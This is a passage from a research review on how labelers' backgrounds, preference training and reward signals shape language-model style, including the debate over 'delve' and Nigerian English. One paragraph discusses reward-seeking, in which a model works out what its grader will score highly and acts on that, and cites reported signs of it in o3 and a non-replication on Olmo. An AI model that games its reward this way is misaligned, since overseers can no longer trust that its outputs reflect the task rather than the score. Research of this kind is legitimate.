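Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied output, designed so that the optimum matches the labelers' split. In tests on two small models, the bonus reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. A substantial mismatch remained, which again suggests that real training does not reach its theoretical optimum.

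In the two-group example, developers pool the comparisons anonymously, so the reward model's training data don't show which group made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a reward model fitted to this kind of data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

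Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but with three, the majority's favorite can lose. Suppose 60% of labelers rank a formal answer first, a plain one second and a chatty one third, while 40% rank them plain, chatty, formal. The formal answer beats each of the others in 60% of direct comparisons, so its average is 60%. The plain answer beats the formal one only 40% of the time but always beats the chatty one, so its average is 70% and it earns the higher reward. Without the chatty answer, the formal one would have won. The model that generated the candidate answers can therefore affect the outcome as much as the people who ranked them.

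Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the formal answer's supporters all pretended to like the plain answer least, the plain answer's average would drop to 40% and their favorite would win. That takes coordination and some idea of what the labels are for. Katya had neither, and her vendor never told her what the client would do with her work.

Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of American aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and gain one unit each when the chatbot leaves the grants out, while each low-income student loses ten. Leaving the grants out does more harm than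 good on average, but it still wins 80% of comparisons. At β = 0.1 and even starting odds, the chatbot would omit them by about a million to one. Removing the low-income students from the data would make no visible difference to its answers, so finding no trace of a group in a model's behavior is poor evidence that the group was missing from the workforce.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how large such losses can get. Their measure, distortion, compares the average benefit people could get from the best available model with what they get from the trained one. The best guarantee they found is for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over any other model's. Standard RLHF does worse, and exponentially worse when the developer limits how far the model may move from its starting point.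 These are worst-case results, and the losses on ordinary datasets may be much smaller.

Hidden context can come from the instructions raters receive, as well as from differences between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed an alternative to the ordinary reward model that estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer. They tested it on data for which Anthropic had asked some raters to look for helpful answers and others to look for harmless ones. The method detected the conflict between these two goals without information about it, whereas an ordinary reward model would have averaged the two sets of judgments.

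### When a program checks the answer

If the rewards are instead verifiable, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the same formula leaves the relative odds of two correct solutions unchanged because both earn the same reward. This stage should therefore preserve most of the style that earlier stages established, including whatever labelers or a teacher model contributed.

A style can still become more common if its solutions are right more often. Suppose that formal solutions are right 60% of the time and informal ones 50%, and that the model starts out equally likely to use either. With a small β, the optimum is roughly the starting model with its wrong attempts removed, so the odds of a formal solution rise only to 1.2 to 1. If the model cannot learn which attempts are right and can only choose between styles, the difference of 0.1 in average reward raises the odds to 2.7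 to 1 at β = 0.1. Both are far below 17 to 1. If a developer drops the penalty, this limit disappears, and the more successful style can keep spreading for as long as its advantage lasts.

Experiments broadly support the view that reinforcement learning changes little of the text. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their top-ranked next tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions and sampling from the original model everywhere else recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Most of the wording in a successful solution can therefore come from the original model.

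*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also finds small, gradual changes inside the models. But the changes were concentrated in features related to formatting, and adjusting those features alone recovered around 80% of the gain. So an unusual layout in a reasoning model's output, which one might attribute to labelers, may have come from practice on problems with known answers.

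### Which habits spread

A habit can also spread because it accompanies something useful. For example, labelers in one office might always end a worked solution by checking the arithmetic, and introduce the check with "kindly confirm". If checking improves accuracy, reinforcement learning will favor solutions that contain a check, and the phrase may spread too. The phrase should lose this advantage once the model produces enough checks without it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that gets it selected.

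*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a quantitative framework that breaks down the training pressures making a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favors strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high score and acts on that.

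An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives a reason to expect this. A trick that works on one kind of problem improves only when the model practices that kind, whereas a general strategy can improve with practice on any kind. Adding more kinds of problem therefore helps the general strategy, if what the model learns about it in one setting carries over to others. The toy model makes the unrealistic assumption that learning to do a task directly doesn't also improve the reward-seeking approach to that task.

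By this reasoning, varied training on problems with known answers should do little to strengthen a preference for one synonym over another, because that preference doesn't help solve any of them. It should do much more to strengthen a general way of working, such as checking each step. Labelers who write worked solutions may therefore have a more lasting effect through their methods than through their vocabulary.

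Reward-seeking could also spread labelers' tastes, because a model that had learned to work out what its grader likes might apply those preferences to questions no labeler judged. Whether ordinary training produces such models is unsettled. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported signs of reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect.

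## Do labels depend on who gives them?

In the hypothetical example of groups A and B, one group preferred formal wording 60% of the time and the other 45%. Five large studies help show whether real groups of labelers differ that much.

Three papers collected judgments of the same texts from people with different backgrounds. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) asked people around the world how offensive they found online comments. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) asked people whether a chatbot's replies were safe. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) gave Americans four tasks and released the results as the POPQUORN dataset.

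The other two studies let people chat with language models about topics they chose themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), from a project called HUMAINE, then compared which models people preferred. Letting people choose their topics makes groups harder to compare, since two groups may favor different models simply because they asked about different things.

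| Study | People | Location | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davani and colleagues (D3CODE) | 4,309 | 21 countries in eight regions | Offensiveness of 4,554 comments in English |
| Aroyo and colleagues (DICES) | 173, and a separate group of 123 | India and the US; US only | Safety of 990 and 350 chatbot conversations |
| Pei and Jurgens (POPQUORN) | 1,484 | US | Offensiveness, politeness, reading questions, rewriting emails |
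| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations |
| Petrova and colleagues (HUMAINE) | 23,404 | UK and US | 28 models, two at a time |

### Offensiveness, safety and favorite models

Davani and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between people from different regions, so region made only a small difference. North Americans agreed with one another about 1.3 times as much as with people from other regions, while people from China and culturally related countries agreed no more with one another than with people from other regions. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the researchers had deliberately included many disputed comments.

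Comments that mentioned religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One complained about transgender athletes and feminism. The majority in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries called it offensive, while the majority in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian and Chinese regions did not. A developer who moved the labeling from North America to Western Europe would have received the opposite label for this comment. But as few as three people in a region could have labeled a given comment, so some of these reversals are probably chance.

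Half of the participants received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language, but the regional differences were significant with or without it. A short guideline evidently does not make people in different regions judge alike.

Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania also said they did not understand about 6% of the comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese region. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since the comments were in English. Perhaps people in some places are more reluctant to tell a client that they don't understand, in which case their labels would include more guesses.

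Within the United States, Pei and Jurgens found small gaps between groups of raters on a five-point scale, after accounting for which text people rated. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Men and women did not differ significantly. For the politeness of work emails, the largest gap between any two groups was also about 0.3 points. When other participants rewrote emails to sound more polite, the average politeness score rose from 2.8 to 3.6, more than twice the largest gap between groups of raters.

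Aroyo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, had people in the United States and India rate conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Their paper concentrates on the American raters, so it doesn't establish how much the two countries differ. Google's safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work, disagreed with the majority of American raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

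Kirk and colleagues gave the participants in PRISM no guidelines and encouraged them to raise controversial subjects. The model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Chance may explain part of these shifts, because random samples of 100 participants had no consistent favorite among the top ten models. All participants spoke English, and *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, criticizes PRISM as heavily Western and lacking diversity of values.

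In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and tenth among Britons of that age. A workforce of recent graduates could therefore leave a different trace from one of retired teachers in the same town. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

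### Tasks with a right answer

Groups should differ much less when a task has a right answer. Even people who disagree about values tend to agree that accuracy matters. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it was for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful, the average scores were 86 to 89 out of 100. The average for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, and answers varied widely.

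None of the five studies asked people to check a proof. The closest task is POPQUORN's reading comprehension test, in which people highlighted the answer to a question in a short passage. Pei and Jurgens found that performance varied with education, age and race. On a scale from 0 to 1, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people who had finished only high school, and people in their early fifties scored 0.12 higher than the youngest adults. Pei and Jurgens relate the racial gaps to unequal education in the United States.

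These groups differed in how often they found the answer, though, not in what they thought should count as one. A second reader or an answer key can correct a missed answer, but not someone's view of what is rude. For reasoning data, this is another reason to expect little trace of a labeler's country in final answers, provided that reviewers catch the mistakes. Workers with less training in mathematics might supply more wrong solutions, but that would reflect their skill, and a developer could find the same problem in any country.

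Labelers' backgrounds can matter more in the parts of reasoning data without an answer key. Two mathematicians may accept the same proof but disagree about whether it skips too many steps. A reasoning model may also have to work out whether a request is harmful before it responds, and labelers who supply examples of that reasoning make the kind of judgment on which Google's experts and raters disagreed. This is an inference from ratings of comments and chats, since the studies did not compare groups of labelers on worked solutions.

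### Why individuals differ more than groups

A person's background is a poor predictor of their ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including parts of POPQUORN and DICES, into a collection of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They trained a small Llama model to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number for that person, or both.

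When the model had seen other ratings by the same person in training, giving it that person's traits improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it their identification number helped far more. Giving it both was barely better than giving it the number alone. For people the model had never seen, traits barely helped. Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the earlier gain came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. The model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals, without learning how, say, older women tend to rate.

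Other research is divided. Orlikowski and colleagues cite Biester and colleagues (2022), who found no relevant association between labelers' backgrounds and their labels, but also Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that traits predicted ratings better than identity did. All the raters in the five combined datasets lived in the United States, so the experiment could not test nationality. Studies that do cover several countries also found differences among people within a country. Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) found that interpretations of online hate varied by country, but more by individual. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers in each country rated how culturally sensitive test items were, and they agreed only moderately, averaging 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

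People in the same country differ in religion, age and how much they argue online. When Davani and colleagues sorted their participants into six groups by moral values, the groups cut across regions. A person's own moral concerns also affected their ratings more than the average concerns of their country did. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the variation either. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people rated emotional scenarios, and each person's departures from the consensus on one half of the scenarios correlated at 0.66 with their departures on the other half.

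POPQUORN's significant group differences are compatible with *Beyond Demographics*, which shares data with it, because a real difference in group averages can be of little use for predicting any one person's judgments. Suppose taste for formal wording follows a bell curve in each of two countries, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. Nationality then accounts for 1% of the variation between people. If we pick one person at random from each country, the one from the more formal country will have the stronger taste for formality only 56% of the time.

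Training pools many people's choices, so even this small difference could matter. If each person picks the formal wording when their taste for formality is above the midpoint between the two countries' averages, 54% of people in one country and 46% in the other will pick it. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to use either wording. Training it to the theoretical optimum at β = 0.1 would produce formal wording in 83% of answers with labelers from the first country and 17% with labelers from the second. So a group of labelers could leave a trace in the model even though their traits fail to predict their individual choices.

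But a small workforce may not represent its country. About 40 labelers worked on InstructGPT. If a developer hired 40 people at random from each country, the group expected to be less formal would be the more formal one about one time in five. The labelers would then have caused the model's style, but an outsider who linked that style to their nationality would be wrong.

### Who gets hired

Real labelers are not a random sample of their countries' people. Davani and colleagues accepted only people who reported strong English and passed five control questions. Vendors and developers select more strictly, as Katya's interview and OpenAI's tests for InstructGPT's labelers show. A Kenyan who speaks fluent English, has a good computer and passes a test written in San Francisco may have more in common with an American who passed the same test than with most Kenyans.

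Screening can have a large effect. In the example of the two countries, suppose the designers' taste lies midway between the two averages, and the vendor keeps only applicants within one standard deviation of it. The vendor would still accept about two thirds of applicants, but the gap between the countries' averages would shrink from 0.2 standard deviations to about 0.06. Guidelines and regular checks would presumably narrow it further.

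How labelers are selected can also create differences that have little to do with nationality. If a vendor hires practicing lawyers in the United States and recent graduates in Kenya, the two groups may write very different answers because of their age and profession. In a comparison of models trained on their answers, this would look like a difference between American and Kenyan English or values.

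### Error or information?

If Indian and American labelers disagree about whether an answer is offensive, a developer could correct one group or learn from both. Coyne argues that the right choice depends on which of three roles the labelers have.

Coyne calls it extension when labelers answer as the designers would, so any group that departs from the designers' view has made an error. If labelers instead supply evidence, the meaning of a disagreement depends on the question. At least one group is wrong if they disagree about a safe dose of a drug, but both may be right about what their own communities find offensive. A developer who treats the minority's labels as noise in the second case discards what it was trying to measure. Finally, labelers may hold authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public with a say in how the system behaves. Their disagreement is then like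 a split vote, which the developer needs a fair way to settle.

The raters and the experts in DICES disagreed on a third of the conversations. On this account, the raters were wrong if their job was to apply Google's policy, and the experts were wrong if the raters' job was to report what the public considers safe.

Coyne would give labelers different roles for different questions. Designers may decide whether their product sounds excited or neutral, so extension suits matters of style. Offensiveness calls for evidence about community standards, and political controversy calls for labelers with authority. By this reasoning, designers could treat an unwanted tone that came from labelers' regional habits as a defect, but a regional difference over what counts as an insult would be worth keeping as information.

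The role a company gives its labelers also affects how likely they are to leave a trace. OpenAI stated that it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, and it screened labelers accordingly. Coyne contrasts this with Anthropic's early work, in which the company mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. If both companies had hired the same mix of people, more of the labelers' own opinions would probably have survived in Anthropic's data than in OpenAI's.

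Labelers often have to guess their role, so one may apply what they take to be company policy while another gives a personal opinion. OpenAI told labelers to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying by whose standards, and Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why labelers agree so little. If workers who can easily lose their accounts are quicker to guess what the client wants, labels from two countries could differ even when people there hold the same views.

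## Vocabulary and register: "delve" and the Nigerian English hypothesis

The best-known claim that labelers' nationality left a trace in a language model concerns the word "delve". In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a Guardian newsletter, Alex Hern (2024) argued that ChatGPT overuses the word because Africans helped to train it. By then about half a percent of articles on PubMed, a database of medical research, contained "delve", 10 to 100 times the share of a few years earlier. Hern concluded that many researchers were writing with ChatGPT.

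The argument rests on the claims that AI companies outsource feedback work to countries where English-speaking workers are cheap to hire, and that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. According to Hern, the workers wrote examples in their own English, and ChatGPT learned to write "slightly like an African".

Hern offers little evidence connecting these claims. The article gives no figures for Nigerian usage, and the only worker it names is a content moderator in Nairobi, who reviewed content rather than writing a chatbot's answers. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's labelers, nobody who gave a nationality was Nigerian, though about half the labelers did not respond.

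The proposed mechanism changed as the idea spread. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, called it "a pretty solid theory" two days later, but described labelers voting on answers instead of writing them. An article that the blogger ayjay (2025) quotes in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* does not mention labelers and credits the large amount of Nigerian writing on the internet. Labelers who only compare answers cannot introduce a new word, and a word that came from web pages would not be a trace of the labelers.

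### The Nigerian response

Nigerian writers were arguing about "delve" before Hern's article appeared. In early April 2024 the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that seeing the word in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written the email. TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, collected the replies. One user called the word "normal regular parlance in Nigeria and many places". The novelist Elnathan John called Graham's post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking local languages. Uju Anya, an academic, wrote that British and American professors punish African students for using English that the professors don't expect them to know.

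Some replies described problems caused by AI detectors. The journalist Ruona Meyer, quoted by BusinessDay, said her brother wrote a paragraph in front of his graduate school class, and a detector still attributed it to ChatGPT. Another Nigerian had simplified the writing in her thesis to stop a detector from flagging it.

Others explained why their English is formal. Stephanie Busari, an editor at CNN, wrote that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally. In *Artificial Intelligence, Neocolonialism, and the Politics of the English Language*, the novelist Chukwudera recalls that almost every year of school included at least a week of vocabulary lessons. These accounts make it plausible that "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigerian writing, but they are not evidence about who trained ChatGPT.

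The linguist Ugwuanyi (2026) criticizes Hern in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* for calling it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI. Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to mean that Hern considers it undesirable for AI to sound African. That may be unfair, since Hern goes on to worry that people will insult Africans as bots for sounding like the systems they were paid to train. Ugwuanyi's objection to Hern's factual claims is stronger.

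### Where people use "delve"

Ugwuanyi searched a large collection of online news from around the world for "delve into". The phrase appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. It was most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigerian and Ghanaian English were not near the top.

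This shows that "delve" is not distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, who was comparing business English in Nigeria with business English in England and the United States. The collection also includes text published after ChatGPT's release, so some of the national differences could reflect how much journalists in each country use AI.

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared PubMed abstracts from 2020 and 2024 to find words whose use had risen. They set aside words whose rise had an obvious cause, such as "omicron", and kept those that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than people did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. This left 21 word forms, including "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "showcasing". "Delves" rose the most, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

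They then searched the International Corpus of English, a set of matched samples from many countries, and did not find these words especially common in any variety. Most of the national samples contain only about a million words, so a rare word like "delve" may appear just a few times in each. The result is evidence against a large national difference, but the search could have missed a modest one.

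A supporter of the labeler hypothesis could move it from Nigeria to Asia, since the largest groups in OpenAI's survey were Filipino and Bangladeshi. But being able to switch countries weakens the hypothesis, because labelers come from many English-speaking countries and chatbots overuse dozens of words, so some word will match some country by chance. Ugwuanyi notes that "delve" came ninth in one ranking of the words ChatGPT overuses and thirty-sixth in another, and an account based on Nigerian English should also explain "tapestry" and "testament".

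### Do raters prefer these words?

The hypothesis also requires labelers to reward or write such words. To see where in training the words might come from, Juzek and Ward gave the same abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and measured how predictable the text was to each version, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base model scored 1.616 on human abstracts and 1.633 on ChatGPT's. The chat version, which had been through post-training, scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's. Something in Meta's post-training had therefore moved Llama toward the style of another company's chatbot. The measure covers whole abstracts, so the 21 words may not explain the difference.

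Juzek and Ward then asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 overused words and one with none. Participants showed no significant preference overall. When one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, they chose the other roughly 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance.

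Indian participants did not favor "delve", even though it is common in Indian news, which counts against the idea that people simply prefer the vocabulary of their own country. But by 2024 the word was notorious, and participants may have taken it as a sign of AI. Juzek and Ward also suspect that forcing ChatGPT to insert particular words made those abstracts worse.

Juzek and Ward's second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided both problems. They began by looking for words that post-training promotes. They cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts in half and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, continue each first half. Only Instruct has been through post-training. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base's text to 51.4 in Instruct's, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base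 did, and all but one of them were also more frequent in its output than in the human-written text.

Juzek and Ward attribute this mainly to preference training, because no other difference between the two versions is known to cause overuse. Newer work makes that explanation less certain. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models and finds that the largest shift toward the answers most models give happens during SFT. Part of that shift is just the base model learning to answer questions. But in one example, the base version of a large Olmo model never chose "serendipity" when asked 199 times to pick a word. After SFT the model did choose it, even though the word is rare in Olmo's post-training data, and later stages made it less frequent. A model can evidently come to favor a word that labelers didn't write often.

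For the experiment, Juzek and Ward had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same notes, so that the words appeared naturally. They removed every abstract containing one of the 21 notorious words, so the study does not test "delve" itself. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one abstract had many of the words Instruct favors and the other had few.

They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa, and excluded 46.8% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people preferred the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

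The preference is less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test found it highly significant, but treated all 4,039 ratings as independent even though each person gave up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but tested its estimate against zero instead of 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a difference that large fairly often.

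No word rose more in frequency between Base and Instruct than "nuanced", yet people preferred the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word, against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put readers off, as "delve" seemed to in India. If Meta's labelers reacted the same way, their choices cannot explain why Llama uses "nuanced" so much.

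A preference of 52.4% is small, even taken at face value. Under the assumptions used earlier, preference training could enlarge it to odds of about 2.6 to 1, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent. Written examples or repeated rounds of training might explain some of the difference.

More importantly for Hern's hypothesis, the study had no comparison group from elsewhere. Americans might have preferred the same abstracts just as often. The experiment offers some support for a link between human feedback and vocabulary, but it didn't test whether vocabulary is linked to geography.

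### Llama before and after the Remotasks withdrawal

In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) tested the role of geography more directly by comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. The labeling platform Remotasks left Nigeria in March 2024, after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and before it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians helped train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, post-training should have brought Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English. Chooi skipped Llama 3 because Meta released it only about six weeks after Remotasks left.

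Chooi had the base and chat versions of both models answer the same two sets of questions, then counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers. Chooi used counts from the written part of a Nigerian corpus (about 400,000 words) and an American one (about 7 million) as references. Dividing each count by the total gives a distribution showing how often a text uses each pair.

The Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far apart two such profiles, P and Q, are:

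distance(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M) )

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the same divergence used in the preference-training penalty, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no word pair in common. If a language had only two word pairs, "it is" and "it's a", a writer who used them 80% and 20% of the time would be 0.19 away from one who used them 60% and 40% of the time. Real distances are much larger, because most word pairs are rare and many occur in only one of the two samples. The Nigerian and American corpora are 0.66 apart, and the two base models, which answered the same questions, are 0.61 apart.

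Chooi measures style as the distance of a model's writing from American English minus its distance from Nigerian English. A larger difference means the writing is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance from American corpus | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.7062 | 0.6913 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.7128 | 0.6946 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.7064 | 0.6915 | 0.0149 |
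| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7224 | 0.7091 | 0.0133 |

The base models start with the same gap, which is a strength of the design. After post-training, the gap grows by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrinks by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts.

But the movement toward Nigerian English is only relative, because both chat models end up farther from both corpora than their base models were. Post-training moved Llama 2 away from American English by 0.0066 and from Nigerian English by 0.0033. The contrast between the two models is 0.0049, less than 1% of the distances themselves. Chooi's table gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether another set of questions would give the same result.

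Chooi's best linguistic evidence is about contractions. Chooi searched for the word pairs behind the shift by looking for those that were more common in one national corpus than in the other and that post-training had raised more in one Llama model than in the other. "It is" and "is not" were associated with Nigerian English and Llama 2, while "it's a" and "it's not" were associated with American English and Llama 3.1. Chooi connects this to research on Nigeria, where formal English signals education and many people regard colloquial English as bad English. Younger Nigerians may differ, though. In a survey Chooi cites, 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

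Contractions are a better test than "delve" because they are frequent, but how often a model uses them could also reflect a developer's request for a formal assistant. Chooi replies that a general push toward formality should have affected both models. This argument holds only if Meta wanted the same tone in 2023 and 2024, and Meta may have decided by 2024 that Llama should sound friendlier.

"Delve" itself is too rare in these data to settle the question. Chooi found 7 word pairs containing it in the answers from Llama 2's chat model and 12 in those from Llama 3.1's, which are of similar total length. One use of a word normally belongs to two pairs, so the number of uses may be even smaller. The word is therefore more frequent in the model that supposedly had no Nigerian labelers. Chooi points out that its frequency rose about eightfold from base to chat in Llama 2 and only sixfold in Llama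 3.1, but draws no conclusion from this. The base counts are only 1 and 2, so a single extra "delve" could reverse the order. The word appears in the Nigerian corpus at about four times the American rate, but that figure is based on only 5 word pairs.

The corpora are another problem, as Chooi acknowledges, because they may differ in genre as well as nationality. Besides contractions, the American list includes "i was", "and then" and "do you", which suggest stories and casual writing. The Nigerian list includes "of the", "such as" and "should be", which suggest essays and reports. A model that writes more like a report would therefore appear more Nigerian on this measure, regardless of who trained it.

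Meta also changed other parts of post-training between the two releases, and Chooi compared only one model from each, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the labeling for Llama 3.1 could have happened before March 2024.

The weakest step is the assumption that Nigerians labeled data for Llama 2. Chooi considers it "highly likely" that Meta used Scale AI, the owner of Remotasks, partly because Meta later bought 49% of Scale. Even if Meta was a client in 2023, nobody has documented that Scale gave Meta's work to Nigerians.

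Chooi proposes repeating the measurement for Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks also left Kenya but stayed in the Philippines, so if losing those workers caused the drift, Llama 3.1 should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. If it moved away from both, a change in Meta's methods would be the more likely cause.

### Age, haste and reward signals

Age is one of several other explanations that would fit the same facts without any role for nationality. Juzek and Ward point out that labelers tend to be young and that almost all the overused words were becoming more common before chatbots existed. Labelers may have rewarded the English of their generation and sped up a change that was already happening. In the HUMAINE study, people's favorite models varied more with age than with politics or ethnicity, which makes this explanation plausible. Comparing younger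 and older raters from the same country would test it.

Labelers may also skim. Someone who has to judge an unfamiliar text quickly could treat words like "intricate" as signs of quality. The vocabulary would then be a trace of working conditions, and American labelers under the same time pressure would leave it too.

Juzek and Ward's experiment was poorly suited to detecting this. They excluded people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast, and paid the equivalent of $15 an hour. The people they removed may have resembled hurried labelers more than the people they kept did. Comparing the choices of fast and slow raters would help show whether hurrying affects them.

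A habit can also come from the reward signal. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y", a construction that readers of English and Chinese both associate with chatbots. Five commercial models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen families, used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. Of the 307 uses the researchers classified, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, mostly because the answer had already ruled out X or nothing had suggested it.

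Peng and colleagues then tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". Three of the five scored "not X, but Y" higher in 68% to 77% of the cases where the construction was unnecessary, excluding ties. In all five open model families they examined, the construction became more common after SFT. It became more common again after preference training in the two families where they could check.

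This evidence is observational, and it doesn't completely rule out labelers as a cause, because people may have supplied the preferences that reward models learn from. But a habit shared by models from several American and Chinese companies is hard to attribute to one country's workers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest case of a company tracing a verbal habit to its source. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in other responses.

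OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for sounding nerdy favored the answers that mentioned them in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the personality was switched on, but as mentions of goblins rose in those samples, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the personality. OpenAI also found many creature words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It explains the spread as a loop in which the reward made goblins more common, answers containing them became training examples, and those examples taught the model to mention them more.

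OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the reward, so human judgments could have contributed to it. But the habit followed a personality that OpenAI had designed, and nothing in the account connects the habit to where anyone lived. "Delve" could have spread in a similar way, from a reward for sounding thorough or professional, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

The cause of the older habits remains unsettled. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression with little connection to what the situation calls for. The review describes preference training as a plausible but unestablished contributor to overused vocabulary, and finds few comparable measurements for the newest models. The overused words also change quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million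 words, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A change of labelers could have caused this, but so could a new reward or a deliberate correction.

Wu and colleagues also advise measuring chains of thought separately from final answers, because a phrase that recurs in one may be absent from the other. The tests of "delve" and related words used ordinary chat models, so they provide little evidence about whether labelers' vocabulary appears in a reasoning model's chain of thought.

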